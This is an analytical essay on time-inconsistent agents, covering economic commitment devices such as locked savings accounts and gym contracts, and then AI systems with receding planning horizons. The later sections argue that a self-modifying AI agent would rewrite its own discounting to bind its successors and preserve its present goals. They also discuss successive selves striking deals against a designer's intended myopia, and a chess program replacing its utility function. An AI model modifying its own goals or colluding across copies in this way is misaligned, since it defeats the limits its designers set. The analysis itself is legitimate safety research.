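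Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, because it moves first, can choose the equilibrium, and that it should choose the even one by waiting. But the second self can then reason in the same way, since it now moves first among those that remain and would rather have the third self take 3/4 than take 2/3 itself. If every self picks its favourite equilibrium this way, none ever takes the reward, and the sophisticated agent ends up with nothing, like the naive one.

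A cautious first self will therefore treat the second self's behaviour as uncertain. If it thinks the second self will take the reward with probability p, waiting is worth 2p/3 on average, so it should wait only if p is above 3/4. Binding is then worth 1/6 for any p up to 3/4, and progressively less as p rises from there towards 1. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning calls for a refinement of subgame-perfect equilibrium. He treats it together with the problem of renegotiation, where a group has to find an agreement that it will not later want to replace. Lattimore and Hutter draw the more practical conclusion that the ambiguity is one more reason to give an agent consistent weights in the first place.

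### When foresight changes nothing

In the delay example the reward is all or nothing. A saver can divide what it has, and may behave exactly the same way whether or not it foresees its change of mind. For example, an agent with H = 2 might have a cake to eat over many steps, where its satisfaction from eating an amount c is the logarithm of c, so each further bite adds less satisfaction than the one before.

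The naive agent plans to eat half the cake now and half at the next step. At the next step, its window again covers two steps, so it divides the remaining half between them and eats a quarter of the original cake. It goes on eating half of what is left at every step. The sophisticated agent knows that if it leaves an amount s, its next self will eat only s/2. But the logarithm of s/2 is the logarithm of s minus a constant. This loss is the same for every s, so it doesn't affect how much the sophisticated agent leaves, and it also eats half.

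Pollak proved in 1968 that with logarithmic satisfaction this happens whatever the discount weights. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, generalise his result to satisfaction of the form

c^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ),

where a larger θ means that the agent is more reluctant to let its consumption vary from one period to another, and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. They find that the discount weights don't affect which agent saves more. The sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one in every period if and only if θ is 1 or more. If θ is below 1, it saves less.

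To see why, compare two agents with the same weights that differ only in their forecasts. Unlike the other, the sophisticated agent expects its later selves to spend its savings in a way it doesn't like, so it gets less satisfaction from whatever it leaves them. This gives it a reason to save less, because saving achieves less, and a reason to save more, to make up for the waste. At θ = 1 the two reasons cancel out. Above 1 the second reason is stronger, so the sophisticated agent saves more than the other, and below 1 it saves less.

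Naive and sophisticated receding-horizon agents can save very different shares of the cake. Groneck and colleagues assume that the agent gives some weight to every future period, but their formula for each self's best choice still works if the weights beyond the window are zero. With H = 2 and many steps left, the naive agent saves 50% of the cake at each step for any θ. The sophisticated agent saves about 62% if θ is 2 and about 38% if θ is 1/2.

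A campaign to make people aware of their own inconsistency could reduce saving among those who already save too little because they give too much weight to the present. Many people would expect awareness always to help, but Groneck and colleagues point out that this intuition is based on a sophisticated self reacting to naive later selves, when the later selves are sophisticated too. The result depends on each self consuming a share of its wealth that does not vary with how wealthy it is. With risky labour income or limits on borrowing, the share does vary, so an earlier self can influence a later one by leaving it more or less, and the result no longer holds.

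The naive and the sophisticated agent value binding differently even when they behave alike. In the logarithmic case with H = 2, the first self wants to eat half the cake at step 1 and half at step 2, but its next self will eat only a quarter of the cake at step 2. The first self would be equally satisfied with that outcome or an even split of about 71% of the cake. The sophisticated agent would therefore give up as much as about 29% of the cake to bind its next self, while the naive agent would give up nothing because it expects its next self to follow the plan anyway.

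An outsider also cannot tell from how the two agents eat that either is inconsistent. A time-consistent exponential discounter with logarithmic satisfaction also eats a fixed share of what is left at each step. *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight* (Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner, 2021) shows this in a more general model. If the discounter's weights halve with each step, that share is one half, the same as for our two agents. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls a plan like theirs "effectively consistent", meaning that an agent with changing tastes follows it but a single unchanging set of preferences would also produce it. Such an agent may look consistent in everything it does until someone offers it a way to bind itself.

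### Deals among selves

In the odd equilibrium of the delay example, the first self takes 1/2 and the second gets nothing. Both would do better if the first waited and the second took the 2/3, and no later self would be worse off, so the selves seem to need only an agreement. Zhang (2023), in *Is a Sophisticated Agent Always a Wise One?*, gives a more extreme case, in which the only equilibrium is to do nothing, although another plan is better for every self before the final instant. Zhang compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if neither had. He argues that one agent has no reason to play against its own future selves in this way, even though two strangers may lack the trust to cooperate.

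The delay example suggests that trust may be a problem even here. Once the first self has waited, it has nothing left to bargain with. If the second self expects the third to take the reward, it gains 1/12 by breaking the agreement and waiting for the 3/4. It will then keep the agreement only if it cares about a promise to a self that has already acted.

Suppose, though, that the selves do keep such promises. In *IID vs Myopia*, Demski uses the term "generalised objective" for what Lattimore and Hutter describe as a changing list of discount weights. Demski observes that if an agent takes every Pareto improvement, meaning every change that makes at least one of its selves better off and none worse off, its behaviour must fit a single list of weights that no longer depends on which self is deciding.

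If the agent can also choose between plans at random, a plan maximizes some weighted sum of the selves' totals whenever no other plan is better for every self. Each total is a sum of rewards at particular dates, so we can add up the weights the selves give each date to get one list of weights tied to dates. An agent with such a list is time-consistent.

When a receding-horizon agent's successive selves have equal say, their combined list of weights covers many more steps than any one self's list. Suppose there are a hundred successive selves with H = 2, so each cares about only the next two steps. Only the first self cares about step 1 and only the last cares about step 101, so each of those steps has a weight of 1. Two selves care about each step from 2 to 100, so those steps each have a weight of 2. Together, the selves act like an agent that cares about 101 steps.

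Such a deal lasts only while each self keeps counting its predecessor's interests. Step 50 has a weight of 2 because the selves at steps 49 and 50 both care about it. If the self at step 50 counted only itself and later selves, step 50 would have a weight of 1 and step 51 a weight of 2, and the agent would again revise its plans. Demski sees myopia as a refusal to take some of these mutual gains. He conjectures that no training set-up can produce an agent that learns to take all of them, though he notes that many systems will modify themselves to become more consistent, which is a reason to doubt the conjecture.

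Deals matter even more when the selves' windows don't overlap. In the button environment of *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button gains 1 point now and loses 10 in the next episode, and no self has a motive to bind its successor. Each self after the first ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 if they all press, and every self gets 0 if none of them does. The post describes a deal in which each self refrains if and only if its predecessor did. This deal is worth 9 points to every self that has a predecessor, although none of them cares about the future.

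The order of events again makes the deal fragile. By the time an agent has to keep its side, its predecessor has already pressed or refrained. If the agent refrains, it gives up 1 point and cannot change what its predecessor did. The first agent has no predecessor, so it would give up the point and get nothing in return. If it presses, the second agent has no reason to refrain, and neither does any agent after that.

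Superrationality, the idea that an agent should choose as if others who reason in the same way will make the same choice, might lead the agents to keep the deal. Successive selves of one system are likely to reason alike, and to know it. An agent that is inclined to refrain from pressing the button can take this as a sign that its predecessor refrained too. An agent may also refrain without any deal if it doesn't know where in the sequence it is. In one variant, pressing the button takes 10 points from each agent after step 1,000. An agent that gives itself more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains by pressing.

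*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a deliberately "dumb" decision theory to keep agents pressing the button. Such agents would betray copies of themselves, break any deal they pretended to accept, and never turn themselves into agents that cooperate. Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action will cause, meets most of these requirements but not the last, because a causal agent that expects to face many such dilemmas can gain by changing its decision theory beforehand. A reader argues in a later comment that current reinforcement learning, which strengthens individual actions, teaches reward-seeking agents to betray in these dilemmas if they meet them in training, while selection among whole policies might favour collusion instead. The reader agrees that it is hard to guarantee that such an agent won't modify itself.

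Problems that involve prediction can give even an agent with consistent weights a motive to bind itself. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum in an open box. Once the predictor has acted, taking both boxes always yields more, but the agent will find the closed box full if the predictor foresaw that it would leave the open one. Demski imagines an agent with ordinary exponential discounting that meets this problem repeatedly, at long intervals. Each time, it wants to take both boxes now but leave the open one in future, so it would want to bind its future actions. This conflict doesn't depend on the agent's horizon, so a fixed-deadline agent that met the problem more than once before its deadline could have it too.

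A receding-horizon agent can resolve the conflict between its selves through deals or through binding, and a first self that can bind the others has little reason to bargain. In the delay example, a lock that makes the second self take the 2/3 gives the first self the most it can get. The second self can offer only its own conduct in return for a concession, and the lock already secures that. The first self might still prefer a deal if binding left it worse off than the concession would, or if it couldn't foresee the circumstances well enough to fix the later choice in advance. A superrational agent might also hesitate to bind its successors, since doing so would be evidence that its predecessors had bound it, but this worry doesn't apply to a first self that knows it is the first.

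An agent can end up with a single list of weights if one self binds the others or if the selves strike a deal, but the resulting horizons are very different. If the first self with H = 2 binds all the others, they all use its weights, which are 1 for steps 1 and 2 and 0 for every later step. The agent then has a fixed deadline at step 2. If a hundred selves strike a deal as equals, the list runs to step 101. A designer who builds an agent to look two steps ahead could therefore end up with a horizon about fifty times as long if the selves learn to bargain before one of them can bind the rest.

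## Commitment devices in economics: theory and evidence

A first self that can lock in the second self's choice gets what it wants without making a deal with it. Economists call such a lock, or a penalty that serves the same purpose, a commitment device. They have worked out which everyday assets can work as commitment devices, and have offered devices to savers, smokers and gym members to see who accepts them.

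The people in this research mostly want their later selves to wait longer for rewards. A receding-horizon agent wants its later selves to take rewards sooner, because they would otherwise put them off until after its own window has closed. But both have to foresee the conflict and decide whether it is worth preventing.

### An asset that takes a period to sell

The economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), set out the standard model. A consumer gives satisfaction in the present period a weight of 1, and gives later periods the weights

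βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, usually close to 1, and β, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything except the present. Economists call these weights quasi-hyperbolic because they resemble a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Psychologists had found roughly that shape in experiments on animals and people.

In period 1, the consumer gives period 3 δ times the weight of period 2. In period 2, the consumer gives period 3 βδ times the weight of period 2. When β is below 1, the consumer has present bias, and each self wants the next one to be more patient than it will be. This conflict disappears when β is 1, which makes the consumer an exponential discounter.

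Laibson gives this consumer two assets that pay the same interest. The consumer can spend the liquid asset at once, but selling the illiquid asset or borrowing against it takes one period. An unbiased consumer would have no reason to prefer the illiquid asset, but a biased one can use it to limit what the next self can spend.

Suppose β = 1/2, δ = 1 and there is no interest. The consumer has 120 to spend over three periods, and its satisfaction in each is the logarithm of what it spends. Logarithmic satisfaction makes each self want to spend in proportion to its weights. The first self's weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so it wants to spend 60, 30 and 30. The second self's weights on periods 2 and 3 are 1 and 1/2, so it would divide the remaining 60 into 40 and 20. To prevent this, the first self puts 30 in the liquid asset and 30 in the illiquid one. The second self would like to spend 40 but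 has only 30 available. It can start selling the illiquid asset, but the money won't arrive until period 3, when the first self wanted it spent.

| Situation | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Illiquid asset available | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Illiquid asset, but 40 of the 120 arrives as wages in period 2 | 53.3 | 40 | 26.7 |
| Illiquid asset, but the consumer can borrow against it at once | 60 | 40 | 20 |

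A sophisticated first self would give up about 3.5 of its 120 to have the illiquid asset available, and a naive one nothing.

The third row shows that an earlier self can lock up only what it already controls. The second self spends all its wages, and the first self's best response is to spend less and lock up more for period 3. Laibson uses this to explain why household spending follows income closely, even in households with plenty of wealth.

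In the last row, the second self uses instant credit to borrow 10 against the illiquid asset and spends 40, the same as it would without the lock. Laibson notes that the share of American families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989. He calculates that, if β is 0.6, consumers would need a one-off payment worth 9% of a year's output to make up for the arrival of instant credit. Personal saving in the United States fell from an average of 7.3% of disposable income between 1946 and 1984 to 5.3% in the following decade. This fits the model, but much else changed in those years.

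Later selves may also get help undoing a commitment, which weakens it. Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv (2015), in *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters*, model voters who tie up their wealth in illiquid assets and then want to get at it. The government responds by running up debt, voters respond by rearranging their assets, and this creates demand for still more debt. Laibson leaves contracts that would force tomorrow's self to pay money into savings out of his model for a similar reason. Tomorrow's self could renegotiate such a contract, and American courts generally won't enforce a penalty if the other party has lost nothing.

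### Locked accounts and deposits at risk

The best-known field test of whether people want commitment devices took place at a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, and the bank offered a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients picked a date or a target amount and could not withdraw anything until they reached it, except in emergencies. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the restriction. Even so, 202 of the 710 (28.4%) opened one.

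After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. This average includes people who turned the account down, and the increase equals about 81% of what clients had saved before. The estimate is imprecise, however. A third group received a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts, and the locked account's advantage over that visit, 288 pesos on average, was not statistically significant. The advantage is clearer in the share of clients whose savings grew by more than 20%, which a few large savers can't distort. That share was 6.4 percentage points higher in the offer group than in the visited group.

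Half the locked accounts never received a deposit after the opening 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year. But clients renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date, even though they could have withdrawn the money.

A client with a target amount could also get around the restriction by borrowing the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, showing the bank that the target had been met, and withdrawing everything. Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did this.

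If present bias creates demand for commitment savings accounts, people who show it in a survey should be the ones who open them. Among women, those who were impatient about immediate payments but patient about later ones were 15.8 percentage points more likely to take up the offer. Among men, the difference was small and not statistically significant. In another Philippine trial, with 10,000 offers of a commitment savings account, Karlan and Zinman found that 23% of people accepted and that the interest rate had no clear effect on how much they saved.

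A locked account can also protect money from a spouse or a demanding relative, so opening one doesn't prove that someone wants protection from themselves. A contract that Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested with smokers is harder to explain that way. Smokers paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of the smokers offered the contract, 11% signed up. They put an average of 550 pesos at risk, roughly what they had been spending on cigarettes over six months.

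At a surprise test after twelve months, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. Between 9% and 15% of the control group had quit, depending on how one counts those who missed the test. Money was no longer at stake, so the contract probably helped some smokers form a habit that outlasted it. But 66% of the smokers who signed failed to quit.

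Giné and colleagues cite an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students set themselves binding deadlines for coursework. The deadlines improved their work, although the students did not always choose the best dates.

### What signing up reveals

A high failure rate might mean that people knowingly gambled on a difficult goal, or that they misjudged themselves when they signed. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, designed a savings contract that helps to distinguish these explanations. In a trial with 913 people in the Philippines, half were offered a contract that committed them to regular deposits, with a penalty they chose themselves for missing them. Of those offered the contract, 27% signed. The offer raised average savings by 585 pesos by each person's goal date, about four times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals.

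This average includes the 55% of signers who defaulted and paid a penalty of about a day's wage. John doubts that bad luck was the main reason, because illness or lost income would have stopped some people partway, and nearly everyone either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. She also found that 80% of signers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed, and suggests that many picked one too small to change their behaviour.

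Her model shows how this can happen to people who underestimate their present bias. Suppose someone earns 100 in each of two periods and wants to buy something that costs 180 but is worth 220 to them. They have to save 80 in the first period to enjoy 220 instead of 100 in the second. That is a gain of 120, so the plan looks worthwhile in advance. But when the time comes to save, a person with β = 1/2 counts the gain as only 60 and would rather spend the 80.

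A penalty of 20 is just enough to make this person save. A larger one would add needless risk, because they would also have to pay it if they lost their income and couldn't save. (These figures ignore the small chance of that.) But if they wrongly expect their β to be 0.6, they think they will value the gain at 72 and that a penalty of 8 will be enough. When the time comes, they spend the money and also pay the penalty, so they would have been better off without a contract. Because people in the model choose the smallest penalty they think will work, even a slight overestimate of β leads to default.

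Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, question whether people who sign such contracts are trying to control themselves. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went often enough over the next four weeks. Someone who cares only about the money has no reason to prefer the conditional payment. Yet 64% chose it when it required 8 visits, 49% when it required 12, and 32% when it required 16.

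Some of the apparent demand for commitment in these figures must have come from confusion about the offer or from mistakes in valuing it. The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% chose that. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, though few people can want both.

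Carrera and colleagues also warned a random group that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. The warning made people more aware of their present bias but reduced demand for contracts to go more. This makes sense because someone who expects to miss the target even with a contract also expects to lose the $80. On average, members had a β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. The researchers estimate that taking the 12-visit contract left members $18.69 worse off on average.

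Carrera and colleagues also measured how much members wanted to change their own behaviour by asking what they would pay for a reward for each gym visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would pay more, they must also value the reward for getting them to the gym. By this measure, members would pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit they got themselves to make. They wanted to influence their later selves, but whether they signed a contract was a poor guide to how strongly they wanted to.

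### Why so few people buy a lock

Laibson (1997) noted that over two-thirds of American households' assets were illiquid, including homes and pensions, and so could act as commitment devices. However, people have other reasons to own a home. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), Laibson counts a restriction as commitment only if it brings no other benefit, such as a tax break. He observes that the market offers very little commitment of this kind, except where behavioural economists or their students have helped to set it up.

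His explanation is that a present-biased person weighs the harm they expect from their later selves against the flexibility they would lose and the price of the device. He illustrates this with a one-hour task. The cost of the hour averages $20 but varies unpredictably from day to day, between $0 and $40 in his main example. Each day of delay costs another $5. The agent has β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Before the first day, it can commit to doing the task that day or leave the decision to its later selves. The commitment can't make an exception for a busy day, because nobody else can verify how busy the agent is.

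If the agent fixes the day in advance, it pays $20 on average. If it doesn't, each later self will do the task when the hour costs less than about $14.70, and the expected total, including the cost of delay, is about $16. The agent does better to leave its later selves free, even though it knows they will procrastinate. Perfectly patient later selves would do the task whenever the hour cost less than $20, for an expected total of $15, so procrastination costs the agent only about $1, compared with $5 for fixing the day in advance.

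To bind itself, an agent must either know enough about the future that a fixed choice will still be good, or have a device that adapts to circumstances. The agent in the earlier example that wants a reward of 2 at step 3 meets the first condition, because it knows every reward in advance. If the rewards could change in ways that no contract anticipated, it might prefer to leave the choice to a later self that partly disagrees with it.

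Binding must also be worth more than it costs. In Laibson's example, a free commitment is worthwhile if each day of delay costs between about $11 and $37. Below that range flexibility is worth more, and above it the later selves do the task at once anyway. Even at best, the commitment saves the agent less than $2. Laibson puts the cost of setting up a contract at roughly $5, including the effort, so the agent would never buy one. He cites an experiment in which people were happy to commit when it was free but not when they had to pay. A machine that could edit its own settings might be able to bind itself for almost nothing, so even a slight conflict with its later selves could make binding worthwhile.

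Finally, the agent must expect its later selves to harm it enough. If the agent in the example has a β of 0.7 but believes its future β will be 0.85, it sees a benefit only when delay costs between about $15 and $27 a day, and never expects to save more than about 50 cents. If it believes its future β will be 1, it sees no benefit. Laibson doesn't think many people are that naive, so he regards naivety as only part of the explanation.

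Partial naivety can therefore either discourage or encourage commitment. In Laibson's example, where a commitment is always effective, it makes the agent less likely to commit. In John's model, where the agent chooses the size of the penalty, it can lead the agent to underestimate what a commitment will cost, and so to choose one that fails.

### When someone else arranges the choices

An outside party can restrain an agent that would never pay to restrain itself. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, describes how private institutions come to restrict their members' choices. Some people join because they want the restriction, and others join because existing members have done well, without needing to understand why. Even a naive planner can end up bound for the second reason, because it can judge by other people's results without forecasting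 its own behaviour.

Restrictions are not always necessary. According to Ashraf and colleagues, Benartzi and Thaler let American employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Employees could withdraw at any time, but most didn't, and participants' saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. In the gym study, Carrera and colleagues calculate that paying everyone a fixed amount per visit would do more good than offering commitment contracts, for the same average increase in visits. They estimate that the best payment is $7.54 a visit. Such a payment also reaches people who don't know they have a problem, and nobody loses a large sum for narrowly missing a target.

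In *A Tractable Continuous-Time Model for Designing Interventions for Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Akagi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study how a designer should set rewards for a time-inconsistent agent that has to make progress on a task before a deadline. At each moment the agent plans the rest of the work in whatever way seems least costly at the time, follows the plan for an instant, and plans again. It may do part of the work and then give up. Although the task has a deadline, the agent's preferences still shift as time passes, so it is not a fixed-deadline agent.

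Akagi and colleagues prove that if a designer can divide the reward into a given number of stages, stages of equal length with equal rewards are best. Adding more stages always increases the agent's final progress, up to a limit that doesn't depend on how the agent discounts. With very short stages, each reward follows almost immediately after the effort that earns it, so how the agent discounts the distant future hardly matters.

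A designer can also change which tasks are available. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, give the example of an engineer with β = 1/2 who is building an AI system to analyse documents. The engineer's team lead wants a thorough evaluation, and offers a reward of 36 for finishing. The engineer counts the effort of the next step in full and everything later, including the reward, at half. Three routes to the finish each begin with a step that costs 10:

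| Route | Effort at each step | How costly it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10, 10, 10 | 20 |
| Simplified | 10, 8, 8 | 18 |
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 16 |

The engineer gives up if a route seems to take more than 18 units of effort, half the reward. Left alone, they take the shortcut. If the team lead removes it, they take the simplified route and still skip the evaluation. So the team lead also adds a link, which takes 1 unit of effort, from the end of the simplified route's first step to the thorough route. The engineer starts on the simplified route as before. After the first step, finishing that route seems to take 8 + 8/2 = 12, while crossing over seems to take 1 + (10 + 10)/2 = 11, so the engineer crosses over and completes the evaluation.

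The team lead has exploited the engineer's inconsistency without curing it. An engineer with β = 1 would have compared 16 with 21 and stayed on the simplified route. The change doesn't benefit the engineer, who does 31 units of work for a reward that the shortcut would have earned with 22.

An outside party doesn't need the agent to foresee anything, but it needs an accurate forecast of its own. With these numbers, the two changes work only if β lies between 0.5 and about 0.58. A more impatient engineer would give up at the start, and a more patient one would not cross over. Belova and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard even when the designer knows β exactly and the network of tasks is almost as simple as a tree, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also find an efficient method for tree-like networks whose routes to the finish have only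 a few different total costs.

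## The successor a receding-horizon agent would choose

People can't decide today what they will want next year, so a saver who wants to restrain their later selves needs an external constraint, such as a locked account or a penalty. A program that can edit its own code might be able to decide what its later self will want. It could change the planning window that self will have instead of limiting what it can do.

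A receding-horizon agent that can freely modify itself does best, by its present weights, to stop its window from moving. Its deadline is then fixed, so it becomes a fixed-deadline agent. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) describe the same change in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, for an agent with a different kind of discounting. The argument for a receding-horizon agent is an inference from Miller and Yampolskiy's construction and the theorems on time consistency, not a published result. The calculations below are also new, except those with a cited source.

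### Why the window should stop moving

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent judges a successor by the rewards it expects inside its own present window.
2. It predicts correctly what each possible successor would do.
3. If it changes nothing, a later self will give up some reward inside the present window for reward beyond it.
4. Changing its later selves' weights costs the agent less than this loss.

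Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model a self-modifying agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each time it acts, the agent does something in the world and also picks the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They deliberately overestimate the agent's abilities by letting it make any modification at any time. They conclude that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future by its current utility function. Under Premises 1 and 2, a receding-horizon agent does both.

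One of their examples shows why both conditions matter. An AI system plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. If the system judged the future by the utility function it would have then, the change would look perfect. But its current function rewards winning at chess, and by that standard the change is very bad, because the modified system would have no reason to win.

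Everitt and colleagues use "harmless" to mean that the agent will not change its behaviour for the worse by its own standards. But their agents discount exponentially, so an agent that does not modify itself keeps its goals. A receding-horizon agent's weights change at the next step unless it modifies itself, so it has to act if it wants its current weights to govern its future choices. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent pursue it too. This gives a receding-horizon agent a reason to modify itself, although it gives most agents a reason not to.

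At time k the agent values the rewards up to step k + H − 1. A successor with a frozen window adds up exactly the remaining rewards in that window, so it will always do what the present self would have done in its place with the same information. No successor of equal ability can give the present self a higher expected total. A successor with a moving window could match it only if the newly visible steps never affected its choices, and premise 3 rules that out. Once the window is frozen, all the agent's selves weight the rewards in the same way, so none of them wants to reverse the change before the deadline.

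Other successors can tie with this one. In a world without surprises, a program that carried out a list of the right actions would do equally well. So would an agent that kept the deadline and took up a new goal afterwards, since the present agent is indifferent to everything after that deadline. Premise 3 can also fail. If the agent never expects to face a trade-off between rewards inside and outside its window, as in most board games, it gains nothing by freezing the window and may leave it moving.

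*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) reaches the opposite conclusion, that agents will choose not to modify their utility functions or the way they discount. Hibbard's discount function depends on the delay until a reward, which allows a receding horizon, where every delay up to a constant has a weight of 1 and longer ones have a weight of 0. The results differ because Hibbard's agent values a plan by assuming that at every later step it will take the best action according to its current weights. It is therefore a naive planner, and it sees no reason to bind its later selves because it expects them to follow those weights anyway. As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard also proves only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, not that all of them do.

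### The same move for a hyperbolic discounter

Miller and Yampolskiy consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as broadly capable as a person. They suppose that it weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday the system knows that on Tuesday it must choose between a reward of 16 immediately and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the two are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it prefers that its later self wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

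To prevent this, the system can change its weights to

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the time since it made the change. If it does so on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and it waits. As any given date approaches, t falls by one each day and m rises by one. The weight on that date therefore stays what it was at the moment of the change, and the system passes the test for consistency in *Time Consistent Discounting*.

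A receding-horizon agent can do the same thing. It gives a weight of 1 to rewards with t < H, and can replace this condition with t + m < H. Its window then shrinks one step at a time, like a fixed-deadline agent's.

Freezing the weights makes the hyperbolic discounter more patient over time and the receding-horizon agent less patient. When the hyperbolic discounter makes the change, it gives tomorrow half the weight of today. Nine days later it gives tomorrow 10/11 of the weight of today, and after 99 days 100/101. The receding-horizon agent looks less and less far ahead until it has nothing left to care about. So someone who knows only that an AI system will make itself time-consistent can't tell whether it will end up more or less far-sighted.

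Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the system can't be content with its later self's choices, because if it were, it would already share the later self's preferences. But an agent can have inconsistent preferences without objecting to what its later self does. An agent with H = 1, for example, has no stake in anything its next self does. Their other argument is more useful. Omohundro allowed that an agent might change its goals to influence others, for example by acquiring a visible dislike of giving in to blackmail so that nobody tries it. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an inconsistent agent's later selves are in a sense other agents to it, so it may change its preferences to change how they behave.

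### Twelve units and three steps

Suppose an agent with H = 3 has 12 units of something to consume over many steps. Unconsumed units earn no interest, and the agent's satisfaction at each step is the logarithm of what it consumes. A sum of logarithms is largest when the product of the amounts is largest, so we can score each outcome by multiplying the amounts the agent consumes at steps 1, 2 and 3.

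The first self's best plan is to consume 4, 4 and 4, which scores 64. But at step 2 the window covers steps 2, 3 and 4, so the agent divides the remaining 8 units among three steps instead of two. It consumes 8/3, and at step 3 it consumes a third of what is left, which is 16/9. The score is 4 × 8/3 × 16/9, or about 19, and about 3.6 units remain that have no value to the first self. Foresight alone doesn't help, because with logarithmic satisfaction naive and sophisticated planners consume the same amounts.

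With only 8 units, a successor with a frozen window would consume 8/3 at each of the three steps, which also scores about 19. The first self would therefore be as satisfied with 8 units and a frozen window as with 12 units and unbound later selves. If it foresees the problem, it would give up as much as a third of its units to freeze its window.

The table compares four successors that each inherit all 12 units. The patient one is an exponential discounter whose weights shrink by 5% per step, so it consumes 5% of the remaining units each step. The last column shows how many units a frozen-window successor would need to match each score.

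| Successor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Left over | Score | Equivalent stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen window | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 64 | 12 |
| Receding-horizon copy | 4 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 3.56 | about 19 | 8 |
| Patient exponential discounter | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 10.29 | about 0.19 | 1.7 |
| One-step agent | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patient successor is far worse for this agent than a copy of itself, because it still has more than 85% of the stock when the first self's window closes. The first self would give up 10.3 of its 12 units to have a successor with a frozen window instead. An agent like this would not build a far-sighted system merely because it could achieve more in the long run.

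The one-step agent comes last because satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, which makes a step with no consumption infinitely bad. If satisfaction were the square root of consumption, the one-step agent would give the first self a total satisfaction of about 3.5, and the patient agent would give it about 3.1. The frozen window would still be best, with 6.

### Wanting later selves to spend

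The agent with 12 units wants its later selves to use everything up by the end of step 3, whereas present-biased savers want their later selves to wait. An illiquid asset helps those savers but would make this agent's problem worse. This agent would do better with food that spoils or a voucher that expires after step 3.

The direction of binding also matters to anyone who will need the stock later. An unbound receding-horizon agent keeps two thirds of its remaining stock at each step, so it never runs out completely. If it freezes its window, it removes a conflict among its selves but uses up the entire stock by the deadline.

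Savers who plan over a moving window can fail to smooth their consumption even if they don't discount the future. Tyson describes a consumer who lives for 100 periods, earns no interest, and gives equal weight to every period within a planning window. Income rises until the middle of life and then falls. If the window covers the whole of life, the consumer borrows at first, saves later, and consumes the same amount throughout. If the window is shorter, consumption rises and falls with income, because the consumer ignores income that will arrive after the window ends.

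Tyson's consumer eventually becomes a fixed-deadline agent without modifying anything. The window can't extend past period 100, so if it is 25 periods long, its end stops moving at period 75. From then on, all the consumer's selves plan for the same end date, and consumption is perfectly even. An agent that freezes its window gets this evenness at once, but nothing after the end of its present window then matters to it.

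### Changing goals or limiting options

The first self could also leave its later selves' weights alone and restrict what they can do. Suppose it stores the 12 units so that at most 0.1 of a unit survives past step 3. Saving for after step 3 then achieves almost nothing, so the agent consumes about 3.97 units at each of the first three steps. The score is about 62, nearly as good as with a frozen window.

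The later selves respond differently. At step 2 the agent cares about step 4, when there will be very little to share with later steps. It would give up about 55% of its stock to stop the rest from spoiling. An agent with a frozen window would give up nothing, because it has no use for anything at step 4. An outside constraint therefore has to withstand a determined attempt to undo it by an agent that may be as capable as the one that set it up.

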